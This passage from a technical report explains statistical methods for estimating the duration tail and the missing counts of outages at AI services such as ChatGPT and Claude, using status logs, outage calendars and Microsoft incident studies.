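A rule based on components works a little better. Of the 36 incidents over 3 hours, 11 list conversations, login or one of the API's two main text interfaces. Three of these 11 lasted over 10 hours. Their Hill estimate is 1.28 ± 0.39, compared with 1.02 for all 36. The rule excludes all four incidents over 24 hours, as the mixture predicts, but this is weak evidence because it would happen about 21% of the time even if duration were unrelated to component. The 2026 sample also has no clear kink, with slopes of 1.15 from 3 to 10 hours and 0.93 from 10 to 24.

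An extreme example of a slow fault occurred in Claude's add-in for Microsoft Office. IsAIDownNow's record of it begins on November 24, 2026 and lasts 164 hours and 37 minutes. In its first post, Anthropic wrote that core Claude functions were unaffected and that the add-in had disappeared only for people signed in with a personal Microsoft account. It later narrowed the problem to Mac computers and recommended the web versions of the Office programs. The problem originated with an outside provider, which had applied a mitigation by November 27. The record continued for 73 hours after Anthropic announced the mitigation.

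A single record like this can change an estimate. For the nine OpenAI incidents that lasted over 10 hours, the Hill estimate of the tail index is 1.08. Adding a 164-hour incident would lower it to 0.90, and an index below 1 implies an infinite mean. An analyst should therefore read every entry above the threshold and decide whether it was an outage before running the estimator. This takes an afternoon for 20 to 40 entries, and it can affect the result more than the choice of curve does.

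### The calendar's tail

The calendar data lead to almost the opposite conclusion about the tail. They cover ChatGPT for 565 days, and Chu and colleagues report the share of days above several levels of availability. The table converts these shares into days and scaled minutes, counting each minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes.

| Scaled downtime in one day | ChatGPT days | α up to the next row |
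|---|---|---|
| Over 1.44 minutes (below 99.9%) | 61 | 0.19 |
| Over 14.4 minutes (below 99%) | 39 | 0.89 |
| Over 144 minutes (below 90%) | 5 | – |

The slope gets steeper as downtime increases, while in the incident reports it gets flatter. On ChatGPT's worst day, availability was 77.15%, so scaled downtime was 22.85% of the day's 1,440 minutes, or about 329 minutes. This corresponds to an outage of 5.5 hours if it was major throughout, or 18.3 hours if it was partial throughout.

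The calendar also puts an upper limit on the length of an outage. A service in partial outage for a whole day would show 70% availability, and a major outage would lower that further. The lowest daily availability for any of the eight services was 74.17%, for DALL·E, so no service was even partially out for an entire calendar day. Since any outage of 48 hours or more must include a whole calendar day, the calendar contains no continuous outage that long.

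However, the steepening is partly a result of how the calendar records downtime. A daily total can't exceed 24 hours, so the plot must eventually drop to zero whatever the real distribution is. The calendar also splits a 20-hour outage that begins in the afternoon into two days of moderate downtime. An analyst can reduce the effect of this splitting by adding up the downtime of consecutive affected days, which gives an upper limit for the downtime in any outage that spans them. The calendar is still unsuitable for extrapolating to outages that last several days, but it is a good way to check whether an incident reported as long was an outage at all.

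### Mitigation times at Microsoft

Internal records would avoid many of these problems, because they measure the time from the start of a fault to its mitigation and exclude the monitoring afterward. But published studies leave out data on the longest mitigation times. Ranganathan and colleagues chose not to publish any percentile of Microsoft's mitigation times above the 75th, which was about 32 hours in April 2025 and 49 hours in May.

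The April figure is a single point on the survival function, S(32) = 0.25. If the tail beyond that point were a power law, one incident in a hundred would take over 160 hours with α = 2, or over 800 hours (about a month) with α = 1.

About 39 of the 156 incidents lasted longer than the 75th percentile for their month, so the missing data must exist. Those 39 durations are enough for a Hill estimate with a standard error of about 16%. The estimator uses only the ratio of each duration to the threshold, x/u, so Microsoft could publish these ratios without revealing any actual times.

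### What 20 to 30 long incidents can tell

A careful analysis of one company's log often leaves 20 to 30 incidents above the threshold. The standard error of the Hill estimate is then between 18% and 22% of α, which is often precise enough to reject a light tail. For the 36 OpenAI incidents over 3 hours, the log-likelihood is more than 7 units lower for an exponential curve than for each of the three heavier-tailed curves, a decisive difference. A sample of this size can also support an estimate slightly beyond the data, such as the number of incidents over 24 hours from a curve fitted to those over 10 hours.

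The uncertainty grows quickly as we extrapolate to longer outages. Suppose 25 incidents lasted over 10 hours and the estimate of α is 1.0. The standard error is 0.2, so the 95% range is about 0.6 to 1.4.

| Longer than | Expected if α = 1.4 | Expected if α = 1.0 | Expected if α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1.0 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.6 |

The plausible estimates of how often outages exceed ten times the threshold differ by a factor of about 6, and at a hundred times the threshold they differ by a factor of about 40. These ranges assume that the tail is a power law, that the incidents are independent and that the log is complete. They also leave out chance variation in the count of 25 incidents, which adds uncertainty of about 40% in either direction.

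Twenty-five incidents are too few to determine whether the mean is infinite, since the range for α includes values on both sides of 1. They are usually also too few to distinguish a power law from a lognormal. Distinguishing an α of 1.0 from 1.2 would take about 100 incidents over the threshold. OpenAI had nine incidents over 10 hours in 96 days, so collecting 100 would take almost three years, even if every one counted as an outage. For durations far longer than any in the log, the most useful result is a range that covers estimates from several thresholds and at least two curves, with and without the slow minor faults.

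## Estimating what the log leaves out

A curve fitted to a log describes only the recorded incidents, and how much this distorts the estimate depends on which incidents are missing. If some of the shorter ones are missing, the tail can look too heavy, and the curve then predicts too many very long outages. If the longest ones are missing, the tail looks too light.

### How incidents go missing

| What happens | Incidents it mainly affects | Effect on the estimated tail |
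|---|---|---|
| Below the reporting threshold | Short or narrow faults | Too heavy, unless the fit starts above the threshold |
| Never noticed | Faults that trigger no alarm | Too light if these faults last long |
| Noticed but not published | Mostly minor faults | Too heavy; too light if the operator withholds severe ones |
| Published late | All incidents dated by their first post | Slightly too few long incidents |
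| Removed as a false alarm | Real faults that ended before anyone checked | Too heavy |
| Still open at collection | The longest incidents | Too light |

A sharp reporting threshold does little harm if the analyst fits the curve above it. *What 1.8 million real website outages look like*, by the website monitoring company Oh Dear, gives an idea of how many short outages a log could omit. Over ten months, the median outage lasted 1.9 minutes, about 1.4% lasted over an hour, and 0.3% lasted over six hours. If a log omitted every outage under an hour, the share over six hours would rise from 0.3% to 0.3/1.4, or 21%. But the log would still contain about 5,500 outages over six hours, and the slope between one and six hours would still be 0.86. The estimate goes wrong only if the analyst multiplies the 21% by a count of all incidents from another source, such as internal tickets.

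Status pages probably omit many short outages. In Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026), incidents on the status pages of more than 215 services have a median resolution time of roughly 90 minutes, nearly fifty times Oh Dear's median. Part of this gap arises because the services differ and status entries include time spent checking a fix.

A gradual threshold is harder to handle because the log doesn't show where recording becomes complete. If the chance of recording an incident of duration x is proportional to x^β, a true tail index of α appears as α − β. Suppose an operator records half of its one-hour incidents and all of its ten-hour ones. Then β = ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 0.3, and a true index of 1.3 appears as 1.0 between those durations. Extending that slope from 10 hours to 1,000 overstates the frequency at 1,000 hours by a factor of 100^0.3, or about four.

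Late publication matters less for long outages. IsDown's *April 2026* (2026) reports that the aggregator detected 45 outages an average of 22 minutes before the official pages showed them. Losing 22 minutes hardly changes the recorded length of a ten-hour outage. In one case, though, the lead was 3.6 hours, enough to move an outage below the threshold of a fit.

### Who finds incidents at Microsoft

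Microsoft's tickets show whether a person or a monitor detected each incident. Chen and colleagues compare the company's generative AI services with its other cloud services.

| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people found | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents from monitors | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among incidents from people | 6.6% | 4.8% |

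Chen and colleagues think people detected a high share of the incidents partly because the services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The generative AI services had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors reported, compared with 74 for other services.

The 38.3% is a share of detected incidents, so it doesn't measure how many went undetected. But it shows that monitors missed many real faults, and both monitors and people presumably missed others. These undetected faults may have lasted longer than average, because incidents reported by people took longer to mitigate than those reported by monitors. However, part of that difference arose because monitor tickets often link to instructions for fixing the fault.

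False alarms have a smaller effect on the count. If the detection shares include false alarms, they made up about 9% of generative AI tickets and 4% of the others. Counting every ticket would overstate the number of real generative AI incidents by about 10%. But removing false alarms risks removing real incidents too, since a fault that ends before an engineer looks can resemble a false alarm. In Chen and colleagues' high-severity sample, 19.7% of incidents ended without intervention, and the researchers correctly kept these as real incidents. A team that dismissed such incidents would lose mostly short ones.

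Ranganathan and colleagues found a higher rate of automatic detection on Microsoft's inference platform in 2025. Monitors caught 115 of 156 incidents (74%), compared with 61.7% in the earlier study. This isn't good evidence that monitoring improved, for several reasons:

- The 2025 sample contains only severities 2 and 2.5, while the earlier figure covers all severities. Monitors may catch severe faults more easily.
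- Ranganathan and colleagues count an incident as automatically detected if an alert came before any customer report. Chen and colleagues classify detections as human or automatic, and the human ones include those by engineers.
- The 2025 study covers one platform that answers requests. The earlier one also includes services for training and deploying models, many of them unfinished.

A fair comparison would apply one definition to incidents of the same severity on the same service in both periods.

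### Silent failures

In a silent failure, the system reports success but its output is wrong. Ordinary monitors can miss these failures because they look for error codes, slow responses and crashes. Ranganathan and colleagues' breakdown by error code accounts for all 156 of their incidents, so none was purely silent, but Chen and colleagues' sample did include wrong answers that the service returned without an error. The 2025 platform may have had few silent failures or few ways to detect them.

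*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) classifies failures in gateways, programs that pass requests from an application to several model providers. It separates "loud" failures, which trigger ordinary alarms, from silent ones, which return HTTP 200, the web's code for success. Two of the five entries in its catalog are silent.

The first silent failure occurred in the researchers' own test system, which used a mock provider. The system kept the histories of many conversations in shared memory. When requests ran at the same time, one could overwrite another's history, or the model could receive parts of someone else's conversation. Almost all conversations kept their context with five simultaneous sessions, but only about 28% did with 100, even though every request returned a success code.

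The second comes from a public bug report about LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. A model can request several actions in one answer, such as opening two files, and the gateway streams these requests in pieces, each with an index number. A bug gave every request the index 0, so the receiving program joined separate requests into one invalid string and saved it. The error appeared only on the next turn of the conversation, where it looked like a network problem.

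These two cases are good evidence that silent failures exist and of how they can happen. Pandey and Singh reproduced both mechanisms in short programs, and LiteLLM's developers fixed the second bug. But the cases aren't evidence of how common silent failures are in large AI services, because one never affected a real service and all five entries were chosen for having a clear, verifiable mechanism. Pandey and Singh also didn't measure severity. Their claim that the most severe failures are silent rests largely on the argument that undetected faults persist.

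They also argue that bug trackers and postmortems overrepresent obvious failures, because people can only report what they notice. This is plausible, and a larger collection supports the premise that serious faults can occur without any warning. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 such silent errors from the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models. One error cut a model's accuracy on a standard benchmark by nearly 30%, and developers misdiagnosed it for months. Gu and colleagues found these reports by searching for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage", so their collection can't be used to estimate what share of all faults is silent.

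*Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 929 bugs in five inference engines. Over 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash, such as wrong output or hanging. This is only a rough guide to how many bugs are silent, and the true share must be lower because a hang usually causes a timeout. It is also a share of bugs, and one bug can cause many incidents or none.

For an estimate of outages alone, an analyst can exclude silent failures and say so. If severity includes wrong answers, leaving out silent failures could make severe failures seem much rarer than they are, since a fault that nobody notices can continue for months. Finding these faults requires testing the service's answers, for example by regularly sending it questions with known answers. With 100 questions and a normal accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the score by about four points, so the test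 would reliably reveal a large drop in accuracy but not a small one.

### Selection in published studies

Researchers remove more incidents before analyzing a log. Chen and colleagues, for example, excluded tickets that were still active. An incident of length x that starts at a random time within a period of length T has a probability of about x/T of still being open at the end. Over their 45-month study, that probability is about 0.5% for a week-long incident, so the exclusion probably removed few incidents of that length. In a three-month study, the same rule would remove almost 8% of week-long incidents and a third of month-long ones.

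Restricting a study to high-severity incidents can also remove long ones, because Microsoft's least severe tickets took the longest to mitigate. The restriction is useful for studying outages, but the remaining durations don't represent all incidents, so an analyst shouldn't multiply the share of incidents at each duration by the total number of tickets.

Counting only incidents with a stated root cause can exclude a large part of the record. In *Cloud Uptime Archive*, Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) examined cloud failure reports from 2020 and found no root cause in 122 reports from Microsoft and Google, about 46%. Amazon gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

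Excluding incidents with no known cause can raise or lower the share of long incidents, depending on which ones engineers explain. Suppose a company has 80 short and 20 long incidents. If engineers explain half of the short ones and 90% of the long ones, 40 short and 18 long remain, and the share of long incidents rises from 20% to 31%. If long incidents are harder to explain and engineers explain only a quarter of them, 40 short and 5 long remain, and the share falls to 11%. A study can show the direction of the bias by reporting the durations of the incidents it excluded.

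### Open incidents and cutoffs

An incident that is still open when the data are collected is *censored*, meaning its final duration is unknown but longer than its duration so far. *Truncation* means that incidents outside some range never appear in the log.

Censored incidents can stay in the fit. To fit a curve by maximum likelihood, the analyst multiplies together one term for each incident. A closed incident of duration x contributes the probability density f(x). An incident that has been open for c hours contributes S(c), the probability of lasting longer than c. If the fit includes only incidents longer than a threshold u, the analyst divides each term by S(u), which corrects for the truncation. For a power law, the terms are

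closed: (α/u) × (x/u)^(−α−1)

open: (c/u)^(−α)

The value of α that maximizes their product is

α̂ = number of closed incidents / sum of ln(duration/u) over all incidents, open and closed

Open incidents therefore add to the sum but not to the count. In the ten invented outages, those over 40 minutes lasted 55, 80, 144 and 600 minutes. Suppose the longest was still open after 600 minutes, when the analyst collected the data. The table shows the results of three ways to treat that outage.

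| Treatment of the open outage | α̂ | Expected outages over 600 minutes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 3 / 2.29 = 1.31 | 0.09 |
| Treat it as ending at 600 minutes | 4 / 5.0 = 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Treat it as open | 3 / 5.0 = 0.60 | 0.79 |

Leaving the outage out of the estimate lowers the predicted frequency of severe failures by a factor of nine. The term for an open incident is valid only if the fault is still happening, so the analyst should first check whether staff forgot to close the entry.

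Cutoffs in data collection can be hard to notice. In *Characterizing User and Provider Reported Cloud Failures*, Cetin (2021) extracted failures from Downdetector pages that each covered 23 hours and 45 minutes, and counted a failure as lasting while user reports stayed above that page's 75th percentile. Only about a quarter of a page's readings can be above that level, so no measured failure could last much over six hours. The longest for Amazon lasted exactly six hours and the longest for Microsoft 5 hours and 45 minutes, while the official records of Microsoft and Google include failures of more than a week. A curve fitted to the Downdetector durations would have a tail that ends abruptly because of how the failures were measured.

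Because of reporting delays, a log undercounts incidents in the most recent months. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that databases of harmful AI incidents usually record the date of a report, which can be days to months after the event. The paper adopts nowcasting, a correction from epidemiology that uses past delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. In the simplest version, if 60% of incidents normally appear in the log within a month and it shows 12 for the past month, the estimated total is 12/0.6 = 20.

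### Capture-recapture with two sources

Two independent lists of incidents can be used to estimate how many are missing from both. Let n₁ be the number of incidents on the first list, n₂ the number on the second, and m the number on both. The estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The formula assumes that the first list contains the same share of the second list's incidents as of all incidents, so m/n₂ = n₁/N. Suppose a status page lists 40 outages, independent probes (automated test requests) detect 30, and 20 are on both lists. The status page then lists two-thirds of the outages the probes detected. If it also lists two-thirds of all outages, the total is N = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists together contain 50 different outages, so about 10 are missing from both.

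This works only if an outage's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Large outages violate this assumption because everyone sees them. In the invented example below, the status page and the probes each record a fifth of the small outages, independently, and all of the large ones.

| | True number | Status page | Probes | Both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small outages | 100 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 100 |
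| Large outages | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Combined in one calculation | 110 | 30 | 30 | 14 | 64 |

The combined estimate is 42% too low because the overlap from large outages makes both lists look nearly complete. Estimating each group separately gives the right total. In real data, overlap also depends on severity. Talluri and colleagues found that four of GitHub's five major incidents and two of Amazon's four coincided with user reports, while many minor incidents didn't.

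The estimate from Cetin's data for Google's cloud is too unreliable to use as a count of failures. Google's status page listed 442 failures and Downdetector's users reported 42, 12 of which started at times matching failures on Google's list. The formula gives 442 × 42 / 12 = 1,547 failures, more than three times the 472 on the two lists. But Google's list starts ten months before Downdetector's. If Google's failures were spread evenly over time, about 313 fell in the shared period, and the estimate drops to about 1,100. Some of the user reports may also describe faults in the users' own networks, which would add to n₂ without adding to m and make N too high. Large outages that appear on both lists make N too low.

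Matching incidents across databases can cause similar errors. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two databases of AI harms that define incidents slightly differently. One can split a single incident into several entries when news coverage lasts more than four days. Duplicate entries and missed matches both inflate N, the estimated total number of incidents.

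The lists must also come from different observations. IncidentHub's *H1 2026 Cloud and SaaS Reliability Report* (2026) relies on providers' status pages, so comparing it with those pages would show almost complete overlap and no missing incidents. User reports are more independent but vary with the time of day. When GitHub had a major failure on July 13, 2020, its staff began investigating at 4:06 UTC, but users reported nothing until the European morning. If GitHub had fixed the fault before then, user reports might have missed it. Probes that run around the clock avoid this problem, but those that check only for a success code can't detect silent failures, and the formula can't account for incidents that neither source could have detected.

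For the tail, the analyst needs to know only how many severe outages are missing from the log. If an operator published 16 of the 20 severe outages that probes detected, its log covers about 80% of severe outages, so 25 logged severe outages imply about 31 in total. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the tail index. But a log can also miss a large event. In Cetin's data, user reports about Amazon's cloud had their second-highest monthly average in October 2019, when the press reported an attack on its infrastructure, but Cetin found no official entry for an outage.

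With more data, an analyst can let the estimated chance of recording an incident vary with its severity. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) addresses the same statistical problem. It uses the death toll of each recorded incident, and which reporting systems listed it, to estimate the number of unrecorded incidents and the deaths in them. An analyst of outages could use lost user-minutes in place of deaths, but would need several sources and a good number of severe incidents.

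### Openness and the incentive to publish less

Operators have reasons to publish few incidents. Talluri and colleagues argue that a service that listed thousands of small events could tire its users and look unreliable everywhere. StatusGator says regional outages, slow performance and intermittent login failures often stay off status pages, and it names Claude among the services that did not acknowledge recent disruptions.

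Vendors' counts of unacknowledged outages are hard to interpret. StatusGator's *May 2026 Early Warning Signals* (2026) reports 854 signals of possible outages, 695 of which providers never acknowledged. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) lists 87 official incidents at nine AI providers in February and only one unconfirmed incident that IsDown detected. StatusGator covers many other kinds of service, but the size of the difference suggests that such counts also depend heavily on how the vendor detects outages. Both companies sell early warnings, and their totals don't distinguish false signals from outages that a provider concealed.

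A long log may reflect a company's openness. IsDown makes this point about its February figures, in which Anthropic had 55 official incidents, OpenAI had 23 and xAI had none. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents, has the same limitation because vendors with mature disclosure programs are more visible in it. Databases that rely on the press instead overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

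The February figures offer some support for the openness explanation. Anthropic's incidents typically took 30 to 60 minutes to resolve and OpenAI's two to four hours, as one would expect if Anthropic published more small faults. But the difference could also arise if Anthropic had more short faults or fixed faults faster.

User reports suggest that openness isn't the whole explanation. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) describes an analysis of American Downdetector data by Ookla, a network-testing company. Ookla counted days on which a service had more than ten times its median number of reports. Four major AI apps together had 51 such days in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of them. Anthropic's publishing policy can't directly create complaints on Downdetector. But growth could explain part of the result, since a fast-growing service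 would more easily exceed a median that included its quieter months.

The evidence suggests that Claude had more disruptions that users noticed and that Anthropic may also have published more minor ones, but it doesn't show how much each contributed to the 55 entries. xAI's count of zero also doesn't show that its service had no faults. Twitter removed its status page after going private, and Talluri and colleagues still found 13 failures over the following year from user reports.

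A change in one company's publishing policy is easier to recognize than a difference in policy between companies. If the company starts publishing more minor faults, the number of short entries should rise while long, broad outages, probe failures and user reports stay about the same relative to use. If the service has become less reliable, at least some of those other measures should rise too.

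## Allowing for growth, changes in the service and shared causes

The tail formulas assume that incidents are independent and that the process producing them doesn't change. Neither assumption holds for a large AI service, because its use grows quickly, its operator replaces models and products every few months, and one fault can cause several incidents. An analyst can test for each of these problems and correct for some of them.

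### Growth

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in March 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, 2.4 times as many. The table combines these figures with invented incident counts and assumes that each incident affects 1% of weekly users.

| | March 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 500 million | 1.2 billion | × 2.4 |
| Incidents in the month (invented) | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
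| Incidents per 100 million weekly users | 4.0 | 2.5 | × 0.63 |
| Users affected by one incident | 5 million | 12 million | × 2.4 |
| Users affected, summed over all incidents | 100 million | 360 million | × 3.6 |

The count rises by half while the rate per user falls by more than a third, so the operator has fewer incidents for the amount of use it handles. But the average user runs into more of them, 0.3 a month instead of 0.2, because each incident still reaches 1% of users. The total effect more than triples because there are more incidents and each one now reaches 12 million people. Which row to use depends on whether the question is about engineering, one customer's experience or total harm.

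Dividing by exposure also assumes that incidents grow in proportion to use. With counts and exposures from two periods, the analyst can estimate an exponent

b = ln(ratio of counts) / ln(ratio of exposures)

which is 1 if incidents grow in proportion and 0 if use makes no difference. In the table, b = ln 1.5 / ln 2.4 ≈ 0.46. If users doubled again, this would predict 38% more incidents, not 100% more. Two periods can't separate growth from everything else that changed, so a real estimate needs many periods and, ideally, requests as the measure of exposure.

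User reports need the same correction. According to ICTbusiness, ChatGPT had a median of 2,157 Downdetector reports a day in the United States in April 2025 and 1,166 in April 2026, when OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. Reports fell by 46%, and reports per user fell by about 70%. The 70% figure is rough because it divides American reports by worldwide users. People may also have become less inclined to report problems.

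Growth can also distort a threshold. The number of days above Ookla's limit of ten times a service's median reports rose from six in early 2025 to 51 a year later, mostly because of Claude, which had almost no reports until mid-July 2025. About 196 of the 471 days fall in that quiet period, so if Ookla took the median over all 471, it would be roughly the 15th percentile of the days after the quiet period. A median calculated separately for each quarter would avoid this.

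### Breaks in the series

Some changes are too abrupt for a growth correction to account for. Chu and colleagues found that the availability of Anthropic's services declined after April 2024, and suggested product releases and a sharp increase in demand as possible reasons. Other abrupt changes affect only the incident record, such as OpenAI's division of ChatGPT into 12 status components.

An analyst should list the dates of possible breaks before looking at the incident counts, because choosing dates where the counts jump will produce convincing breaks even in random data. The list should separate changes in recording (a new page layout, new components, a new posting policy) from changes in the service (a new model, free access, a new cloud supplier). The analyst can often correct for a recording change by converting the records from both periods to the same form, for example by merging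 the 12 components back into one. For a change in the service, the analyst should fit the periods before and after it separately.

The difference between two periods may still be due to chance. Notebookcheck counted 36 incidents in OpenAI's public log for July 2026 and 19 for August. If incidents were independent and occurred at a constant rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. If clustering doubled the variance of the counts, the figure would be about 13%.

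Changes in the tail are harder to detect. With 25 severe incidents in each period, two estimates of the tail index must differ by more than half their value before the difference is clear. Most logs therefore have too few severe incidents to estimate a separate tail index for every period. A workable compromise is to estimate one index from all the periods and a separate incident rate for each, then check how much leaving out the oldest period changes the result.

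Control charts, a common test of whether a process is stable, give false alarms when the tail is heavy. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) charts the time to resolve for 591 incidents in 2025 at Cloudflare, a network company. Several incidents were above the chart's upper limit, and the post concludes that the process is fundamentally unpredictable. But some incidents would also exceed the limit if the process were heavy-tailed and unchanging. On the usual chart for single values, the limit is the mean plus 2.66 times the average difference between successive values. If durations were lognormal and their logarithms had a standard deviation of 1.25, about 21 of the 591 incidents would exceed this limit without any change in the process, compared with fewer than one on a chart of the logarithms.

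### Runs of incidents

Incidents at AI companies cluster at certain times. In the data to August 2024, Chu and colleagues found far more incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic on weekdays than on weekends, and peaks at all services between about 8 am and 4 pm Pacific time. They attribute the weekday pattern to people using the services for work. Engineers probably also release more changes during those hours.

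Chu and colleagues also measured autocorrelation, the correlation between the count in one period and the count a fixed number of periods earlier. For OpenAI, it was significant at gaps of up to three months in the monthly counts and 12 weeks in the weekly counts. For Anthropic, it was significant at gaps of up to one month in the monthly counts and seven weeks in the weekly counts. The daily counts followed a seven-day cycle at both companies.

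A positive autocorrelation in monthly incident counts doesn't show that one incident causes another. If incidents become more common over time, months with many incidents tend to be next to each other, so the autocorrelation is positive even if every incident is independent. To look for clustering, the analyst should divide the counts by exposure, adjust for the day of the week and recalculate the autocorrelation. Any correlation that remains at gaps of a few days suggests a common cause, such as a faulty release.

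Before fitting a tail, the analyst can group the incidents above the threshold into clusters. A cluster ends when a chosen time, such as three days, passes without another such incident. Only the most severe incident in each cluster goes into the fit. A gap shorter than a weekend would separate a Friday incident from a Monday one with the same cause, so the fit is worth repeating with gaps of one, three and seven days.

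An analyst who keeps only the most severe incident from a cluster should not choose it by duration alone. Between November 12 and 16, 2026, Anthropic had at least six incidents of over an hour, with less than a day between one and the next. Keeping only the longest would retain the Apple sign-up fault and discard the broad failure of November 13. The analyst should remove long but minor faults first, or choose by estimated user-minutes.

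Clustering changes the forecast even when the average number of outages stays the same. Suppose a service has two severe outages a year on average. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is 86%. If they always come in pairs, the chance is 63%, but any year with a severe outage has at least two.

### Outages on the same day

Services from one company often fail together. Claude's outage calendar shows outages on 29 days, and Anthropic's API was also down on 24 of them. For any two of Anthropic's three services, when one was down, the other was down on the same day more than 80% of the time. Data from all three therefore provide little more information about the tail than data from one. OpenAI's services failed together less often, and its API was down on 49% of ChatGPT's outage days.

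Chu and colleagues report no correlation between different companies' outages and suggest that users can keep one company's service as a backup for another's. Their own table leaves some doubt about this, because ChatGPT was down on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days, compared with about 3 expected from its overall rate of 63 outage days in 565.

That prediction includes five months before Claude's series began. The two calendars share 418 days, from July 11, 2023 to August 31, 2024, but the published tables don't show how many of ChatGPT's outage days fall in that period. The table gives the result if ChatGPT's outage days occurred at a constant rate and if the highest possible number fell in the shared period.

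| ChatGPT outage days in the shared period | Expected on Claude's 29 days | Chance of 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 47 (constant rate) | 3.3 | 3% |
| 63 (all of them) | 4.4 | 13% |

The true number probably lies between these, since ChatGPT's outages became more frequent over time. If 85% of both services' outages fell on weekdays, the expected number would rise by 9%. Even if all of them did, it would rise by only 40%, to between 4.6 and 6.1. Seven is therefore somewhat more than expected but well within the range of chance. The open dataset has the actual dates, so anyone can calculate the expected number exactly.

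The data don't point to a shared cloud supplier either. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's Azure and Anthropic on Google's cloud. Character.AI also used Google's cloud, yet it had no outage on the same day as any Anthropic service. Chance alone would produce at most two or three shared days, so their absence is only weak evidence that Google's cloud did not often bring down both Character.AI and Anthropic. Users who leave a failed service could also link outages by overloading its competitor.

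A second provider would have helped a customer on most of these 29 days. ChatGPT had no outage on 22 of them, and on the other seven the two services may have failed at different hours.

### September 3, 2026

On Thursday, September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all had problems within a few hours. Notebookcheck mistakenly calls the day a Wednesday; calculating weekdays from dates avoids such errors. The UTC times come from the companies' status pages, as Notebookcheck reports them.

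| Service | Time (UTC) | Affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 12:37 to 12:56 | Sonnet 5 |
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | Several Opus, Fable and Mythos models |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:58 to 16:55 | 19 components |
| Grok | Not given | xAI confirmed an incident |

Nobody has established a common cause. RTTNews (2026) reported that Azure was also having outages, which had raised speculation about a link. Notebookcheck looked at Azure's status history the next day and found no entry for the East US region, which other outlets had blamed. That history collects Microsoft's reviews of past incidents, so a missing entry after one day doesn't rule out a fault. OpenAI and Anthropic gave no cause. Anthropic does sometimes name suppliers, since six days earlier it had publicly attributed a different fault to a cloud provider.

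The long incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped for 78 minutes. If the two chatbots failed independently, their published uptime for the 90 days to September 4 implies an average of about 3 minutes of joint downtime assuming all outages were full, or 31 minutes assuming all were partial. That average combines many periods with no overlap and a few with an hour or more, so one long overlap doesn't show that the failures were linked. In a dataset of several companies, the analyst can give the three a shared event number, mark the cause as unknown, and run the analysis with and without the link.

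News reports also differ on the number of user complaints. Notebookcheck gives a Downdetector peak of more than 35,000 for ChatGPT in the United States, while RTTNews describes reports climbing from 5,000 to over 74,000 without naming a region. RTTNews may have used a worldwide figure or a running total. ICTbusiness reports that one of ChatGPT's largest disruptions up to April 2026 produced roughly 68,000 American reports in a whole day, which makes a running total plausible. Any record of such a number should include the region, the time of the reading, and whether it is a peak or a sum.

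### Trends in mean repair time

Companies often use the trend in mean time to resolve incidents to judge whether their service is improving. In his report for Google, Davidovič tested whether this average would show a real improvement. He drew two groups of incidents from a company's records, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, compared the two means, and repeated this many times. *Measuring Changes in Breach Rates* (Benninghoff, 2024) quotes the results for three companies, and *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) gives the number of incidents each had in 2019.

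| Company | Incidents in 2019 | Simulations where the mean got worse | Simulations where it improved by 15 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 173 | 38% | 49% |
| B | 103 | 40% | 50% |
| C | 609 | 20% | 64% |

Every simulation included a real improvement, but at two of the companies the mean got longer in nearly two simulations out of five. When Davidovič changed nothing, the mean still came out much shorter or longer in many simulations. Nash's *Rethinking Reliability* (2022) reports a replication with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, in which the mean got longer about a third of the time despite the improvement.

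The long incidents behind most of this noise can be trivial. Nash mentions a quarter in which the video company Wistia's average looked terrible because an update to some logs took 116 hours. An earlier Surfing Complexity post cites Nassim Taleb's result that, for a power law in which 20% of events account for 80% of the total, estimating the mean takes more than a billion times as many observations as it does for a bell curve. That power law has a tail index of about 1.16, close to the estimates for OpenAI's long incidents in 2026.

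Averaging the logarithms of the durations works better, because it limits the influence of the longest incidents. In Benninghoff's later *Measuring Incident Duration*, a test on the logarithms detected a 10% reduction in only 8% of simulations with 100 incidents per group, but in 96% with 4,000. It detected a 50% reduction in more than 97% of simulations with 100. These results match a standard formula for the number of incidents needed in each period to detect a change 95% of the time:

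n ≈ 26σ² / (ln r)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms and r is the new typical duration divided by the old. For the 100 OpenAI incidents from 2026, σ is 1.46. Detecting a 10% reduction in typical duration would require about 5,000 incidents in each period, or 13 years' worth at that sample's rate. Detecting a halving would require about 115 incidents in each period, or less than four months' worth.

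Counts of rare events have the same problem. Benninghoff simulated a company with about one security breach every three years and then cut its breach rate by 25%. In 48% of simulations, the company had fewer breaches in the five years after the cut than in the five years before, and in 29% it had more. A company with one severe outage every three years would learn just as little from its own record about whether its outage rate had changed.

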